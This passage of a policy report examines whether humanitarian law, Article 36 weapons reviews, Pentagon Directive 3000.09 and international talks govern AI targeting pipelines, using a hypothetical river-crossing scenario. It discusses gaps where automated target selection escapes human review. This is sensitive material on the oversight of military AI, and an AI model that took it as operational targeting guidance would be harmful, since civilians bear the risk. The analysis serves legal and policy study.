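- Precautions: the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

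The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but governments and courts widely regard the core of these duties as customary law, which binds every state.

This law binds the people who use a planning pipeline, not the software itself. They must take the same care whether a captain or a language model wrote the plan. At the river, those people are the commander who approves the plan and any officer who approves individual attacks.

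For them, the duty to verify is probably the most demanding. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Less is therefore feasible for an officer with 30 seconds than for one with a day. But at Minab, the attackers set their own deadline, so looking at a recent picture of the school was feasible under almost any reading of the word.

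The duty to choose less harmful methods favours felling trees over shelling the trucks if the trees would delay them about as well. A commander who sees only the software's top three plans can't choose a less harmful one that the software rejected, so asking to see the rejected plans is a reasonable precaution.

Proportionality matters most at the ferry. A ferry carrying army crates might qualify as a military objective, because a civilian object can become one through its use. But the villagers on board remain civilians, and someone has to weigh their lives against the value of delaying the crates. The commander's earlier judgement about trucks on a road can't replace that assessment.

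### Reviewing new weapons

Under Article 36 of the same protocol, states that are parties must determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. They don't have to publish the results, and only a minority have disclosed a regular procedure for these reviews.

A new gun clearly needs a legal review. Planning software is a harder case because it injures nobody by itself, and a ministry could treat it as ordinary office software. But a "method of warfare" is a way of fighting, and a pipeline that picks targets and sends them to a battery surely changes how a brigade fights. Reviewers who examined each part separately might find the gun lawful, the classifier accurate and the planner harmless, without testing whether a limit on fire near a clinic is preserved when the plan passes from one part to the next.

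The person approving the plan also has to know the review's conclusions. If the lawyers accepted the classifier only for roads without civilian lorries of the same model, a commander who doesn't know about that limit may use it unlawfully. A review finished last year also doesn't cover an update installed half an hour before the operation.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It binds the Pentagon and the armed forces but isn't a statute, so the department can revise it. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover a pipeline that ends by changing an enemy network.

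The directive also does not cover planning software on its own. The software could be covered if it counts as part of a weapon system, a term defined in the Pentagon's dictionary rather than in the directive. That definition has included the related equipment a weapon needs to function, which might cover a planner that supplies all of a battery's targets.

Weapons under the directive must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several more concrete requirements resemble the bounded approval for the river:

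- The weapon completes its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it stops or asks for more input.
- Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off.
- The relevant personnel can audit the technology and data sources and explain them.
- Testing continues after software changes, to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

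Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons and other materiel targets, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the process when there is an urgent military need, and Congress has since required the Pentagon to report such waivers.

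The Pentagon's policy doesn't ban any particular kind of weapon, and it doesn't cover early science and technology work, according to Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department had nevertheless treated the previous version as a barrier to developing autonomous systems.

Critics think the directive is too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive doesn't explain what level of judgment is "appropriate", and wrote that nobody appeared to have ever used the review process. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has used the process since.

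A weapon's classification also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Just Security notes that some weapons able to act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous because doctrine requires operators to use them that way. A change in doctrine could therefore change how the weapon operates without any modification to the machine, although the directive would require approval for the new use.

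### The 2026 revision and the new command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. There seem to be no reliable public reports that the update has appeared, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

The memorandum calls for AI that is controllable and respects the chain of command, but it also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It separately orders a policy on AI in national security systems generally, which could cover planning software that the directive does not.

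Arizona senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and from systems that recommend targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons but largely leaves the methods to other guidance.

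*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the most direct proposal for a pipeline. It argues that the software kill chain is itself a weapon system and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should reflect this. Reviewers would then have to examine the chain's connections. Congress may also shape the update to the Pentagon's directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate draft defence bill contains new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but that their passage through Congress is uncertain. A less detailed House committee draft would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues.

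The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want to propose a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

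Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command, because it already forbids combatant commanders to use or modify weapons outside its terms without approval. The command would also have "service-like authorities". The 2023 text requires the services and Special Operations Command to design, test and legally review their weapons. If the new command develops its own weapons, the update would need to give it the same duties. None of the milestones in Vincent's report concerns human judgment. The approved mission emphasises building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, so commanders may soon have many more machines to connect to their planning software.

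### Should American policy require control?

In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting. He first criticizes the "loop", a term that officials use constantly but that, he writes, appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. The loop sets no minimum standard for what a person does, and it draws attention to the operator and away from earlier choices about design and testing.

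His example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship had many people in the loop, but the system confused them about which station controlled the steering.

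The labels are just as unclear for a fighter pilot who "calls plays" for accompanying drones, a role similar to that of the river commander who approves a plan. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers people out of the loop if they give only the initial order.

DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control, though disjointedly, through rules at different stages of a weapon's life. If so, adopting it openly wouldn't require major change. He would apply it to target development and selection as well as engagement, and he sees a gap in the rules on target development.

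The US government explained its preference for "judgment" in a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. On this view, judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A missile that steers itself in its last seconds may carry out the operator's intention better than one steered by hand.

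That is a good argument against requiring manual control, but DiNapoli doesn't ask for that. For a planning pipeline, the scope of the rule probably matters more than whether it says "judgment" or "control". Replacing "judgment" with "control" in Directive 3000.09 would still not cover separate planning software. Extending the existing wording to target development would cover much of it.

### The talks in Geneva

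A UN expert group has spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A 2025 version of its working text described such a weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The text also called for context-appropriate human judgement and control. "Functionally integrated" could cover a weapons battery connected to an AI planner, even if different companies made them. The description would not cover software that only advises a person.

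The convention's parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules. Instead, the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to American opposition.

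The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a significant achievement, since the talks could have ended with no mandate. For now, the outcome places no new duty on anyone who approves a plan.

### Voluntary commitments and the Red Cross

Governments have agreed more easily to broader principles when these were nonbinding. The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. Both cover military AI in general, including decision-support software. But at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

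More than 50 states have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, which also covers decision-support systems. These states promise, among other things, to use auditable methods, test systems for well-defined uses, and provide training that reduces the risk of automation bias. A brigade that followed all of these commitments would have a much better pipeline, but nobody can enforce them against a state that ignores them.

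The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cannot bind states, but its views on humanitarian law carry weight. It wants new treaty rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the targets, area, duration and situations of use for all others. It says decision-support systems should help people make decisions that endanger life but never replace their judgement, and that users need time to question an output and compare it with other information. The ICRC says existing law already requires most of this, so an officer who accepts targets without examining them may already be failing to take the precautions the law requires.

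### Britain and the European Union

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I and reviews its weapons under Article 36. Its 2022 policy on "context-appropriate human involvement" covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout British defence, so it also covers planning software. Officials must follow both government policies, but ministers can change them without a vote in Parliament. Neither policy specifies exactly which handoffs from planning to execution need a person.

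The EU's AI Act sets detailed, binding requirements for human oversight and record-keeping in high-risk systems, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. The company that supplies the river pipeline's planning software wouldn't have to meet these requirements for that system, but it might have to if it sold a civilian version to a port authority.

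| Rules | Planning software | Final weapon | Connection between them | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in attack | Through the people who use it | Through the people who use it | Through the people who use it | Yes; the core duties bind all states |
| Weapons review under Article 36 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes, for the protocol's parties |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes, if autonomous or semi-autonomous | Only as part of a weapon system | Within the Pentagon; senior review can be waived |
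| UN expert group's text | Only if integrated with a weapon | Yes, if autonomous | Probably | No |
| REAIM texts and Political Declaration | Yes | Yes | In general terms | No |
| British policy | Yes, under JSP 936 | Yes | In general terms | Within the ministry |
| EU AI Act | Not if exclusively military | Not if exclusively military | Not if exclusively military | Yes, for other uses |

### The river crossing under two arrangements

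If the brigade is American and an officer approves every attack on a truck, the pipeline probably counts as semi-autonomous, since the directive lets software find, rank and suggest targets provided that an operator selects them. It would then need no senior review. The officer has to verify each target as far as time allows, consider who is nearby, and stop if something looks wrong.

The directive's definition of "semi-autonomous" doesn't set a minimum time for the officer's decision. An approval after 11 seconds, based on an undated note that the villages are clear, still counts as an operator's selection. The directive might not cover the planning software that produced the note.

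If the commander approves only the plan and the software sends each target to a gun that fires automatically, the whole chain is an autonomous weapon system, and the brigade can't use it without the senior approvals or a waiver. Military trucks targeted over two days can hardly count as a "specific target group" that the commander selected, because the directive excludes a general class or type of target. The software's selections don't count as the commander's either, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

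Under humanitarian law, the commander would have to rely on limits and test results to verify trucks that nobody has seen yet. Suppose 400 civilian vehicles use the road during the operation and the classifier wrongly labels 1% of them as military:

400 × 1% = 4 civilian vehicles

An officer watching the drones' live video might recognise some of those four. If the brigade has the video and an officer to watch it, checking each target is feasible, and the commander probably could not lawfully skip it. In a sea battle with no communications and no civilian ships for many miles, approving only the plan would be easier to defend.

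The ferry example shows another weakness. An attack must stop when it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, but if nobody is watching the film of the villagers, this may not become apparent to anyone. The directive helps by requiring a weapon that can't keep to the intended area to stop or seek new input, but only if the software uses the area set in the commander's original plan, not its own revision.

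The second arrangement becomes harder to classify if soldiers at the battery load and fire an ordinary gun at whatever coordinates the software sends. The weapon doesn't quite fit the definition of autonomous, because it can't fire without them. It doesn't fit the definition of semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the target. The directive's special requirements might then not apply, even though software chose every target. The published definitions don't resolve this, though Pentagon lawyers may have an answer.

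### Does existing law already close the gap?

Britain and the United States have long argued that existing humanitarian law is adequate to govern autonomous weapons. The argument is stronger for planning software than it first appears, because the duty of precaution applies to people who plan attacks as well as those who carry them out. A commander who can't verify a target, or doesn't understand the software well enough to predict what it will attack, already has a legal reason not to approve the plan. The gun crew also have duties, however the directive classifies their gun. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime under existing law.

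These duties describe what people must achieve but leave most of the method to them. They don't set a minimum time for review, require the software to show rejected options, or ensure that anyone keeps the record of a lost limit. Two competent lawyers could therefore disagree about whether an 11-second check was all that was feasible while the software was producing 120 changes an hour.

That disagreement is partly about when to judge feasibility. An overloaded officer may have done everything possible at the moment of approval, but the commander could have made better checks feasible earlier by choosing a slower software speed or more than two reviewers. Taking that earlier decision into account fits the duty to plan with care, and it would stop an armed force from using a time shortage it created to excuse poor checks. But the protocol doesn't state this explicitly for software.

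More detailed national rules could settle these points without waiting for a treaty. The Pentagon's update could treat any software that selects targets for a weapon as part of that weapon system, whether or not a gun crew fires the weapon. It could also require a new approval whenever replanning adds a target area. A brigade could still break such a rule, but its lawyers would no longer have to argue about whether the ferry needed a new approval.
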